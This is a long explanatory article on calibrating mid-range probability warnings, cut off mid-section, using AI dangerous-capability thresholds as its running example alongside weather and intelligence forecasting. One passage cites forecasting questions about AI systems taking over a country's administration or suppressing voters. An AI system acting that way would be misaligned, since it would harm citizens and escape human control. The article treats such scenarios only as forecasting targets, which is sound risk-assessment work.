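# Calibration of probabilistic warnings in the middle of the probability scale

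## What it means for a warning to be calibrated

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0% and 100%. Weather services publish such forecasts every day, doctors give them to patients, and AI researchers now make similar statements about whether a new model could help someone cause severe harm. A warning is a probability forecast of something harmful. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 40% of the events to which she gives a 40% chance happen.

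If an analyst says there is a 40% chance that a new AI model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and testers later establish whether it can, neither result would make her wrong. She allowed for both, though she thought it more likely that the model could not. Ebert (2007) made the same point about rain in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, a set of slides for a meteorologists' workshop. She asked whether an 80% forecast of rain was good if it rained, then asked the same about a 10% forecast. She answered that an individual forecast is neither completely correct nor completely incorrect unless it is exactly 0% or 100%.

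One outcome provides only weak evidence about which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the analyst put the chance that the model is capable at 40% and a colleague put it at 20%. If the model proves capable, the result favours the analyst by 40 to 20, or two to one. If it proves incapable, the result favours the colleague by 80 to 60, or four to three. Someone who began with no preference between them would end up 67% in favour of the analyst in the first case, or 57% in favour of the colleague in the second. Had the colleague said 1%, the first result would have favoured the analyst by forty to one. But when forecasts lie in the middle of the scale, taken here as about 20% to 80% because there is no standard boundary, a single case does little to separate a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

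Meteorologists judge a set of forecasts together. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide that weather researchers wrote with other fields in mind, recommends matching many forecasts with a record of whether each event occurred. The statistician Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the usual definition of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when they put the chance of rain near 30%, and likewise for every other value. Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) develops a theory of probability from this criterion that doesn't require repeated trials of the same event, so the set can include one-off events.

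### Three forecasters

Calibration is only part of what makes a forecaster useful. For example, an event might happen in 40 of 100 cases, which could be days or AI models. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is then 40%. Forecaster A says 40% every time. Forecaster B examines the cases and says 20% for one half, where the event happens 10 times, and 60% for the other half, where it happens 30 times. Forecaster C sorts the cases exactly as B does but says 10% and 90%.

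| Forecaster | Stated probability | Cases | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| B | 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| C | 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| C | 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell one case from another. Anyone who knew the base rate could have written A's list without looking at the cases. A lacks discrimination, the degree to which events that happen receive higher probabilities than events that do not. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF for users of its forecasts, gives the same judgement on a system that always forecasts the long-run frequency. A's list would still be of some use if nobody else knew the base rate, as with a kind of event that has hardly happened before, because it would tell people that the rate is 40%.

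B is calibrated. It is also informative, since 30 of the 40 events fall in the half that B marked as riskier. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) describes accurate forecasts of every type by these two properties: no systematic mistakes and high information content.

C has the same information as B but misstates it. The event happened in 60% of the cases to which C gave 90%, and in 20% of the cases to which C gave 10%, so C is overconfident in both directions. Yet C distinguishes events from non-events as well as B does. Pairing each of the 40 events with each of the 60 non-events gives 2,400 pairs. B gave the event the higher probability in 1,200 pairs, the lower in 200, and the same probability in 1,000. C's counts are identical, while A gave the event and the non-event the same probability in all 2,400 pairs.

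A reader who knows C's record can correct its forecasts by reading 10% as 20% and 90% as 60%, which turns C into B. JWGFVR notes more generally that a biased forecast may still discriminate well and that calibration can then improve it. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives a realistic seasonal forecasting example in which events forecast at 65% occur closer to 55% of the time, and users can correct for the gap. This doesn't work for A, because relabelling its single number cannot split the cases into groups.

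Correcting C's forecasts requires a record of how they turned out, though, and assumes that C's habits will not change. Until that record exists, C's forecasts can do damage. Suppose a precaution is so expensive that it is worth taking only when the probability exceeds 75%. A user who trusts C takes it in 50 cases, and in 20 of those the event does not happen. A user who trusts B never takes it. By one common score, C does slightly worse than A, who knew nothing about the individual cases.

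Real forecasts can also sort days well by their chance of rain and still give the wrong probabilities. Ebert tabulated day-ahead rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland, on 346 days of 2003. It rained on 16 of the 34 days with a 70% forecast and on 4 of the 19 days with a 40% forecast, though 19 days is a small sample. The probabilities were too high across nearly the whole scale, but they still separated wet days from dry ones, with rain on only 1 of the 55 days with a 10% forecast.

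The meteorological literature also uses the term "resolution", which is close to discrimination. DTC's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* explains the two as near inverses. Resolution is how much outcomes differed between days with different forecasts, for example 20% and 60%. Discrimination is how much the forecasts differed between days that turned out wet and days that turned out dry.

### Future events and hidden facts

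Some warnings say that something will happen by a given date, while others say that something is already true, though nobody has yet observed it. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) has an example of each. In the first, a television forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. In the second, Barack Obama says, after American troops had killed Osama bin Laden, that it had been "a 55/45 situation" because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was in the compound. His location was already a fact while the president's advisers were still arguing about it.

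A probability depends on the information behind it, so a fact that is already fixed can have a probability between 0% and 100% for someone who doesn't know it. The top card of a shuffled deck already has a suit, but a player who has not seen it is right to put the chance of a diamond at 25%. Dawid defends this use of probability in general. Even someone who believes that the whole future is determined can give an event a middling probability while the circumstances that determine it are unknown.

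The arithmetic of calibration is therefore the same for future events and hidden facts. Deciding by a stated rule whether the forecast was right can be much harder for a hidden fact. If rain is forecast by a certain time and arrives an hour late, the event did not happen. A hidden fact has no such deadline, so somebody has to look for it, and they may find nothing only because they searched poorly. When testers fail to get a model to break into a network, the model may be unable to do it, or they may have prompted it badly.

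JWGFVR admits that forecasters mostly ignore errors in the observations, and says this is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the expected error of the forecast. A rain gauge usually meets that condition, but it is far less clear that a test of a model's abilities does. Putting a date on the warning does not remove the difficulty, because if the warning is that "a model will cross this line by December", someone still has to establish in December whether a model has crossed it.

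A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a developer's or regulator's framework, at which a model could contribute to severe harm and should have stronger safeguards. OpenAI adopted two levels in April 2025. "High" covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could create unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model whose evaluations were still running. Warnings about thresholds often belong in the middle of the scale because people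 have most reason to issue them when the results are alarming but too incomplete for a finding. Once the evidence is clear, the developer can classify the model instead. One reader may take "cannot rule out" to mean 5% and another 60%, so nobody can check the warning's calibration until someone supplies a number.

### Groups and single cases

A and B are both calibrated, but they disagree about every one of the 100 cases. For any case in B's riskier half, A says 40% and B says 60%. Calibration cannot show which of them was right about that case, because both are fully calibrated. Dawid adds a forecaster with a crystal ball, who always says 0% or 100% and is never wrong. She is also calibrated, so three calibrated forecasters give the same case three different probabilities.

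Dawid's explanation is that the three are using different information. A forecaster who knows more will give a range of probabilities to all the cases that a less informed forecaster puts at 40%. If both use their information properly, those probabilities will average 40% in the long run, as B's 20% and 60% do over two equal halves of the cases. In his 1982 paper, Dawid had already argued that a forecast is usually better understood as an estimate of the event itself, which will turn out to be 1 or 0, than as an estimate of a "true" probability attached to the case.

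Dawid tries several stricter tests to see whether one could single out the right probability, using the example of a place where it rains exactly every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% passes the ordinary test there, since it rains on half of those days. The same forecaster fails a test that checks only the odd-numbered days, because the forecasts still average 50% but it rains on all of them. The most demanding test allows the examiner to choose any subset of days using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters work from the same information and pass every test of that kind, the gap between their probabilities shrinks towards zero as the sequence goes on.

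This is a strong result, but it holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change any finite number of her probabilities and still pass, so the theorem doesn't determine a definitive probability for any single case. Small samples can also hide individual errors. Suppose B had badly misjudged one case and put one of the 30 events from the riskier half into the safer half. The safer half would then contain 11 events in 51 cases, or 22%, and the riskier half 29 in 49, or 59%. These rates are too close to the original ones for anyone to notice the error.

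Calibration also depends on which group of cases is used to assess it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), a paper on fairness in predictive algorithms, discusses this as the reference class problem, in which a case belongs to many classes and each may suggest a different probability. Dawid's example is a student called Karl who is about to sit a statistics exam. His failure rate in other subjects gives one estimate of his risk, and other students' failure rate in statistics gives another. Similarly, an analyst might issue equal numbers of 40% warnings about biology and cybersecurity, of which 60% come true in biology and 20% in cybersecurity. She is perfectly calibrated overall, but anyone who relies on her 40% for a cybersecurity warning overestimates the danger by a factor of two.

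Sources disagree about how much a forecaster's record should count when the next warning arrives. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequency has no bearing on the probability of any particular event and that calibration describes a person's whole body of opinion. Dawid holds that a listener may discount the next forecast if the forecaster's probabilities have failed suitable tests, and may place limited confidence in it if they have passed. Dawid's position seems more useful, and his 1982 theorem explains why it gives failure more weight than success. The theorem concerns a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. She must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, so if she is not, an event has occurred to which she gave probability 0.

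The condition about learning each outcome matters a good deal for warnings that take months or years to settle. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a forecaster who does not get this feedback, and who regards a set of events as interchangeable, should expect to be calibrated only if she also regards the events as independent. Suppose ten models are built by the same method, and an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the method produces a dangerous ability in all of them and a 60% chance that it produces it in none. She issues a 40% warning for each model. She knows in advance that the observed frequency will be either 100% or 0%, so her ten warnings test her judgement no better than one would.

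## Getting a probability out of a person or a group

Nobody can check a 40% warning unless the question behind it has a definite answer. The question "Will the next model be dangerous in cybersecurity?" does not have one. One judge could answer yes because the model found a flaw in an old program, and another could answer no because nobody had used it in an attack. Two forecasters who say 70% and 20% may hold the same view of the model and differ only over what "dangerous" means.

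### Writing the question

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation and lists five things that a question must specify. Its example concerns a future OpenAI model. An invented question about Model X, an unreleased model from another developer, appears beside it.

| Part | Abaluck's example | Model X |
|---|---|---|
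| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The developer gives an outside team access to Model X, with its refusals switched off, before 1 March 2027 |
| Event and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | The model gains administrator control of at least 3 of 10 test networks |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | 1 June 2027 |
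| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world | Ten networks that the team lists in advance, with 20 attempts at each |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor | The model gets no human help after the first instruction |

Suppose the question about Model X began as "Will Model X be able to carry out serious attacks?" Replacing "serious attacks" with control of three networks gives the judges something to count, and the deadline stops a forecaster from claiming in 2030 that she was right. Listing the networks in advance prevents the testers from picking easy ones later. The limit on attempts matters because a model that succeeds once in 50 tries would probably pass with unlimited tries and fail with only one.

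Two judges could still disagree. A tester might restart a crashed machine, which one judge would call help and the other would not. The team might never publish its results. Abaluck's five parts also leave out who decides and on what evidence. A version that closes these gaps might read:

*If the developer gives the testing team access to Model X with its refusals switched off before 1 March 2027, will the model gain administrator control of at least three of the team's ten listed networks by 1 June 2027, in no more than 20 attempts at each and with no human help after the first instruction? Restarting a crashed machine does not count as help. The team's published report settles the question. If the team gets no access, or publishes no result by 1 July 2027, the question is void.*

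Two judges with the same report should now give the same answer. The drawback of the last rule is that a developer could cancel an awkward question by withholding access. Judges could disagree more about Abaluck's own example. They can count a million deaths, but to decide whether GPT-7 was a "substantial contributing factor" they would have to estimate how far the attackers would have got with textbooks and a search engine.

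Precise questions can also miss the original worry. A model might take over three test networks and still fail against real defenders who notice it and respond. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a precise question reveals about a vague one. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with numerical criteria. For instance, they turned a worry about AI systems taking over a country's administration into a list of alternatives, one of which was that AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

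Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecast of extinction. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the main comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular questions from forecasting websites. However, the sample is tiny, and the forecasters were predicting their own changes of mind. Even the best question, about large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, averaged only about 6% of the maximum score. The answer to a well-written question about a threshold is likely to settle only a small part of what people want to know.

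### Words in place of numbers

Many forecasters prefer to answer in words. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an official American intelligence estimate from March 1951, which Kent had helped to produce, that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the text, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

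Kent proposed a table of five phrases with numbers attached. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He left "possible" out of the table and wanted writers to reserve it for important events whose chances they could not estimate, without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra is equivalent to this use of "possible". Kent's rule keeps writers from implying an estimate they don't have, but a reader who has to make a decision will still assume some probability.

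More than a decade after the Yugoslavia estimate, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He asked them to translate 41 expressions into chances out of 100, in steps of ten. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers to an expression fell within 10 points of the most frequent one.

| Expression | Analysts' most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
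|---|---|---|
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Respondents agreed fairly well on words that commit the writer to one side of 50%. But "possibly" covered a range of roughly 10% to 80%, and "serious possibility", the phrase that had troubled Kent, was still useless because it covered 25% to 95%. Policy officers also tended to read the expressions as lower probabilities than analysts did, which is a problem if analysts write the warnings and policy officers act on them. Wark ran the survey informally and admitted that colleagues might have compared answers, which would make the agreement look better than it was.

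The current American standard is *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. Three of them cover the whole middle of the scale, with "unlikely" meaning 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55% and "likely" 55–80%. A 40% warning is therefore called "unlikely", just as a 22% warning is, and many readers would find that word reassuring.

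In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers understand these terms as the directive defines them. They gave 924 people, mostly members of the Australian public, eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked for lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had meant. One group saw only words, and another saw the official range in brackets after each term. A third group could open a table of definitions, and a fourth could hover over a term to see its range.

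The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If a reader gives 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they jointly cover, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 66% with the range in brackets, 39% with the table and 40% with the hover text. About half of the people given the table or the hover text never used it, but even those who did averaged only 44% and 49%, respectively. Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely". Their average best estimate for it across all four groups was 29%, so if a writer follows the directive and uses it to mean 40%, many readers will probably think of a lower number.

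### "Fifty-fifty" and coarse answers

Asking for a number avoids having to translate words into probabilities, but some people say "50%" or "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed that several surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had produced suspiciously many answers of 50%. In two studies, they traced the excess to open-ended questions, which leave people to come up with a number. It disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with the options written out.

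*Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* reports a later experiment, with a large sample of adolescents and adults, in which wording also mattered. Answers of 50% were less common when the question concerned a percentage of a population than when it concerned one person. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers gave that answer more often, as did people answering about events over which they felt little control. AI specialists are comfortable with numbers, but they have little control over what a new model turns out to be able to do, so they may also be prone to answering 50%.

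The habit of answering 50% to mean "I don't know" does most harm to tests of calibration in the middle of the scale. Suppose a forecaster answers 50% a hundred times. In 40 cases she means it, and the event happens in 20 of them. In the other 60 she means "I don't know", and the event happens in 6. The observed frequency is 26%, so she seems to overestimate the risk badly, even though her 40 real estimates were perfectly calibrated. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) cites a study by Lehner and colleagues in which intelligence estimates that gave even odds were especially inaccurate, as such a mixture would produce.

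One remedy is to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. Another remedy is to correct the answers afterwards. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) worked on ways to redistribute the excess 50% answers. Asking seems safer, because correcting the whole set of answers can repair an average but cannot reveal what a particular expert meant by 50%.

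The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lets its experts say that they don't know. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes how experts who cannot give a probability choose one or more of nine ranges. An expert who knows nothing can choose all nine, which amounts to 0–100%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would object that this doesn't help anyone who has to act. They argue that a range always implies a single number, because a decision maker with no reason to favour any part of it should behave as if the probability were the midpoint, which here is 50%. But people usually have a reason to favour part of the range. If one in ten earlier models crossed a similar threshold, someone who knows nothing about the new model should start at 10%. EFSA's format at least lets an analyst separate "don't know" answers from real estimates of 50% and replace the "don't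 know" answers with the base rate.

Asking for a range instead of a number can hide differences between forecasts. In *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, an assessment of treatments that kill microbes in animal by-products, EFSA offered experts a box for 33–66%, labelled "about as likely as not", though they could also write in a different range. Suppose a forecaster gives 35% to 100 cases, of which 35 happen, and 65% to another 100, of which 65 happen. If she has to tick that box for all 200, the record will show 100 events in 200 cases. She will still look calibrated, but she will have lost her discrimination, like Forecaster A, who gives every case the base rate. Anyone who would take a precaution at 60% can no longer tell which half of the cases needs it. Any survey with wide boxes carries this risk, including developers' surveys of their own staff, so the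 answer options in Anthropic's survey need checking for it.

Ordinary rounding does much less harm in the middle of the scale than near the ends. Rounding 42% to 40% lowers the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 8%. Rounding 1% to 0% lowers the odds to zero, so a small risk is treated as impossible.

Some practitioners think even the official American ranges are too fine. A writer in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments, argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points and that analysts rarely use the standard. The first objection fits the middle of the scale poorly, because two of the three ranges there are 25 points wide.

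### The Abbottabad estimates

In spring 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Threshold warnings often concern hidden facts of this kind. Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on published accounts of a March meeting at which President Obama heard several estimates. The head of the CIA team put the probability as high as 95%, CIA deputy director Michael Morell put it at 60%, most people seemed to be near 80%, and some were as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion had brought him "not more certainty but more confusion".

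Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have averaged the estimates. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other, the chance of drawing red is 60%. Averaging 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% the same way gives 69%.

That figure depends on counting the four numbers equally. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest estimate, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to doubt the evidence. Removing it raises the average to 78%. They also note that the team leader's involvement in the search may have biased his judgement, and removing his 95% instead lowers the average to 60%. If most of the people in the room were near 80%, averaging over people would give yet another figure. Averaging is still better than giving up on a single figure, but somebody has to choose the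 weights. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue convincingly that analysts who know the evidence and one another should do this before the president sees the result.

They also say that Obama put the odds at about 50/50, and suggest that he had leaned towards caution or fallen back on 50% because the problem was complicated. That is close to the 55/45 he gave on television a week after the raid (replayed by WUSF, 2014). *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that he had concluded the odds were 50/50, citing his complaint about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". If that is right, Obama may have used "fifty-fifty" as survey respondents do, to mean that nobody knew.

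Bin Laden was there, but that one outcome favours the 95% estimate over the 40% one by only a little more than two to one.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would have analysts state, along with a probability, how far it might move if more information arrived. Two analysts can both say 60% about a compound or an AI model. If one expects next week's test to move her estimate to 5% or 95%, it may be worth waiting for the result. The other may expect no test to change her estimate much. ODNI's directive likewise separates likelihood from confidence and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence.

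### When an average is too cautious

Averaging suited the Abbottabad case because the officials had much the same evidence. Morell said that they were "all looking at the same things" and differed because of their past experience. When people have different evidence, the average of their probabilities can be far too close to 50%.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can understate the probability of an event. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two analysts each have a separate clue that points the right way in 70% of cases. Each is calibrated if she says 70% when her clue points to the event and 30% when it doesn't. If the clues err independently, both will point to the event in 49 of every 100 cases where it happens and in 9 of every 100 where it doesn't. So when both analysts say 70%, the event happens in 49 cases out of 58, or 84%. Their average is still 70%, which would be right if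 the second clue merely repeated the first.

The usual correction, called extremising, works with log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a group of forecasters with probabilities *pᵢ*, the corrected probability *p\** comes from

log(*p\** / (1 − *p\**)) = *a* × the average of log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)).

With *a* equal to 1 this is just an average of log odds. A larger *a* pushes the result away from 50%.

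If five forecasters all say 70%, each forecast has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and log odds of 0.85, so the average log odds are also 0.85. If *a* is 2, the corrected log odds are 1.69, the odds are 5.4 and the probability is 84%, the same as with two independent clues. If *a* is 1.5, the probability is 78%. If all five forecasters have independent clues and the base rate is 50%, *a* should be 5 and the probability is almost 99%.

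Nobody can tell from the five answers alone which value is right. If the forecasters have all read the same test report, they have one clue between them, and the group should stay at 70%, because extremising would add confidence without any new evidence. Averaging the log odds of the Abbottabad estimates gives about 75%, and setting *a* to 2 would raise this to 90%, although nobody in the room had a separate clue to justify it. Extremising also overshoots when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because their numbers are already too extreme. Researchers can choose *a* by finding the value that would have worked best on past questions, but this requires a record of settled questions from a similar group, which barely exists for warnings about capability thresholds.

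A less obvious problem is that the formula pushes estimates away from 50% even when the base rate is somewhere else. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. They point out that a combined estimate between 30% and 40% would be wrong, since each analyst would presumably go higher after seeing the other's information.

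If the two findings are independent evidence, the first raises the odds of war about eightfold and the second nearly thirteenfold. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 19 by both factors gives a probability of 84%. A plain average gives only 35%, and the extremising formula with *a* set to 2 moves the estimate in the wrong direction, to 22%. Real arms imports and air force exercises would probably be related, so 84% is too high, but the right answer is still above 40%.

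The solution is to measure how far each forecaster has moved from the base rate instead of from 50%. If their clues are independent, one adds all the movements in log odds to the log odds of the base rate. For the five forecasters at 70%, the combined probability is then almost 99% if the base rate is 50%, but exactly 70% if the base rate is 70%, because none of them has moved. If the base rate is 90%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is about 1%. People may disagree about the base rate for a new kind of AI capability, and that disagreement can matter more than the choice of *a*.

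### Independent estimates and discussion

The two analysts could avoid the formula by talking to each other. Once both know about the arms imports and the exercises, each can judge how closely these are connected and give a new estimate. No calculation from 30% and 40% alone could do this, because the numbers leave out the evidence behind them. This is the main argument for discussion, and it is strongest when people know different things, such as when one person has run a model's biology tests and another knows how laboratories work.

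Discussion can also destroy information. If a senior person speaks first and the others shift towards her number, five estimates may hold no more information than hers alone. Their agreement then looks like independent support, and anyone who extremises the result will add confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. Discussion may not even produce agreement. The members of Kent's board worked through the text together and still had odds from 20% to 80% in mind.

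Groups can get some of the benefits of both independent judgement and discussion if members first give their numbers privately, then share their evidence, and then give numbers again. EFSA's assessment of animal by-products began this way, with experts given nearly five weeks to provide probability ranges for 52 combinations. They were encouraged to write down their reasons and did not discuss their judgements with one another at that stage. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention other ways to combine opinions: experts can rate their own credibility, debate whose estimates deserve most weight, or appoint one member to assign the weights. All of these depend on someone's judgement of the experts, and an expert may rate herself highly just because she is confident.

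For a threshold warning, the private first round seems worthwhile even if the group publishes only its final number. It shows whether people agreed before they talked, and their reasons show whether they were using the same test. If the group keeps a record of both rounds, it can later check whether discussion made the estimates more accurate or only more similar.

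## Scoring forecasts and separating calibration from discrimination

To judge whether a group's forecasts were better before or after discussion, statisticians use scoring rules, which assign each forecast a penalty that depends on both the probability and the outcome. Counting correct calls is a poor way to compare the two sets, because forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as correct whenever the event happens.

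### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 40% warning scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so the same warning scores 0.92 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. Evaluators average either score over many questions, and lower is better.

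Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability she believes. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, proves this for the squared error in one line. Let the true chance be *p* and the reported probability *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² with probability *p*, and *q*² otherwise, so the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

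The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*). The other term is zero if she reports *p* and positive otherwise. If *p* is her own belief, the same algebra shows why she should report it.

Squaring the error is essential here. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%.

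*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) covers two awkward consequences of the formula in the middle of the scale. First, even perfect forecasts score well above zero. A forecaster who knows that the chance is 50%, and says so, scores 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Perfect forecasts of 20% or 80% average 0.16. Second, small errors add little to the expected score. Saying 50% when the chance is 60% adds only 0.01. By comparison, if the true chance rises from 10% to 20% and the forecaster follows it perfectly, her expected score gets worse by 0.07.

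A ten-point error adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score anywhere on the scale, but it adds more to the expected logarithmic score near the ends. Saying 50% when the chance is 60% adds 0.02 to the expected logarithmic score, and saying 1% when the chance is 11% adds 0.17. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, and the average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. This happened to a Korean space weather agency in a comparison of solar flare forecasts by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a wrong zero as "an unforgivable sin". His objection is weaker when somebody has declared a catastrophe impossible and it then happens. For forecasts between 20% and 80%, the choice between the two scores rarely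 matters much.

### How many questions a comparison needs

If errors barely change the score, evaluators need many questions to detect them. For example, if each event in a long series has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 60% will beat one who always says 50% by 0.01 per question on average. The first forecaster scores better by 0.09 when an event happens and worse by 0.11 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation of the gap on a single question is about 0.098, nearly ten times the average gain.

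Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.098 divided by the square root of *n*. The expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 370 questions. Even then, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of reaching it, because the actual gap is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Raising her chance to 80% takes about 750 questions.

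If the better forecaster reports the true chance *p* and the other reports *q*, the difference between their scores reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 15.4 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q* − *p*)² forecasts.

| True chance | Worse forecaster says | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 1,475 |
| 60% | 50% | 370 |
| 60% | 40% | 92 |
| 5% | 15% | 73 |

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions. Detecting a ten-point error takes about five times as many questions at 60% as at 5%, because outcomes are more variable in the middle of the scale. Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help, since it requires about 374 questions, compared with 370 for the Brier score.

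The better forecaster is likely to score better well before the gap is significant. With 100 questions, the one who says 60% beats the one who says 50% about 82% of the time. Aldous found similar odds in simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities spread from 5% to 95%. In 87% of them, a perfect forecaster beat one whose typical error was ten points, and in 78%, a forecaster with ten-point errors beat one with fifteen-point errors. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation in which a forecaster who missed the true probability by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one about 24% of the time over 50 questions.

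Identifying the best forecaster in a large field is harder than comparing two. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to thirty percentage points. The most frequent winners ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. To explain this, he considers 100 questions, each with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random expects 26, but luck moves her total by about a point either way, so she has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among hundreds of such contestants, some almost certainly will. Aldous admits that his contestants err independently, whereas real contestants read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. He adds that a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if contestants care about their expected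 score. Someone who wants only to win the prize does better by exaggerating.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score gap by its standard error and can allow for correlation between successive gaps. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe the calculation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Allowing for correlation doesn't add information, so the first section's ten warnings about models built by the same method would still count as roughly one question.

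### Splitting the score into parts

A single average doesn't show whether a forecaster states the wrong numbers or fails to tell cases apart. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in 1973. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write out his formula, which groups together all forecasts with the same stated probability:

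Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

- Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all forecasts.
- Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, averaged in the same way. Murphy's term for it was "resolution".
- Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

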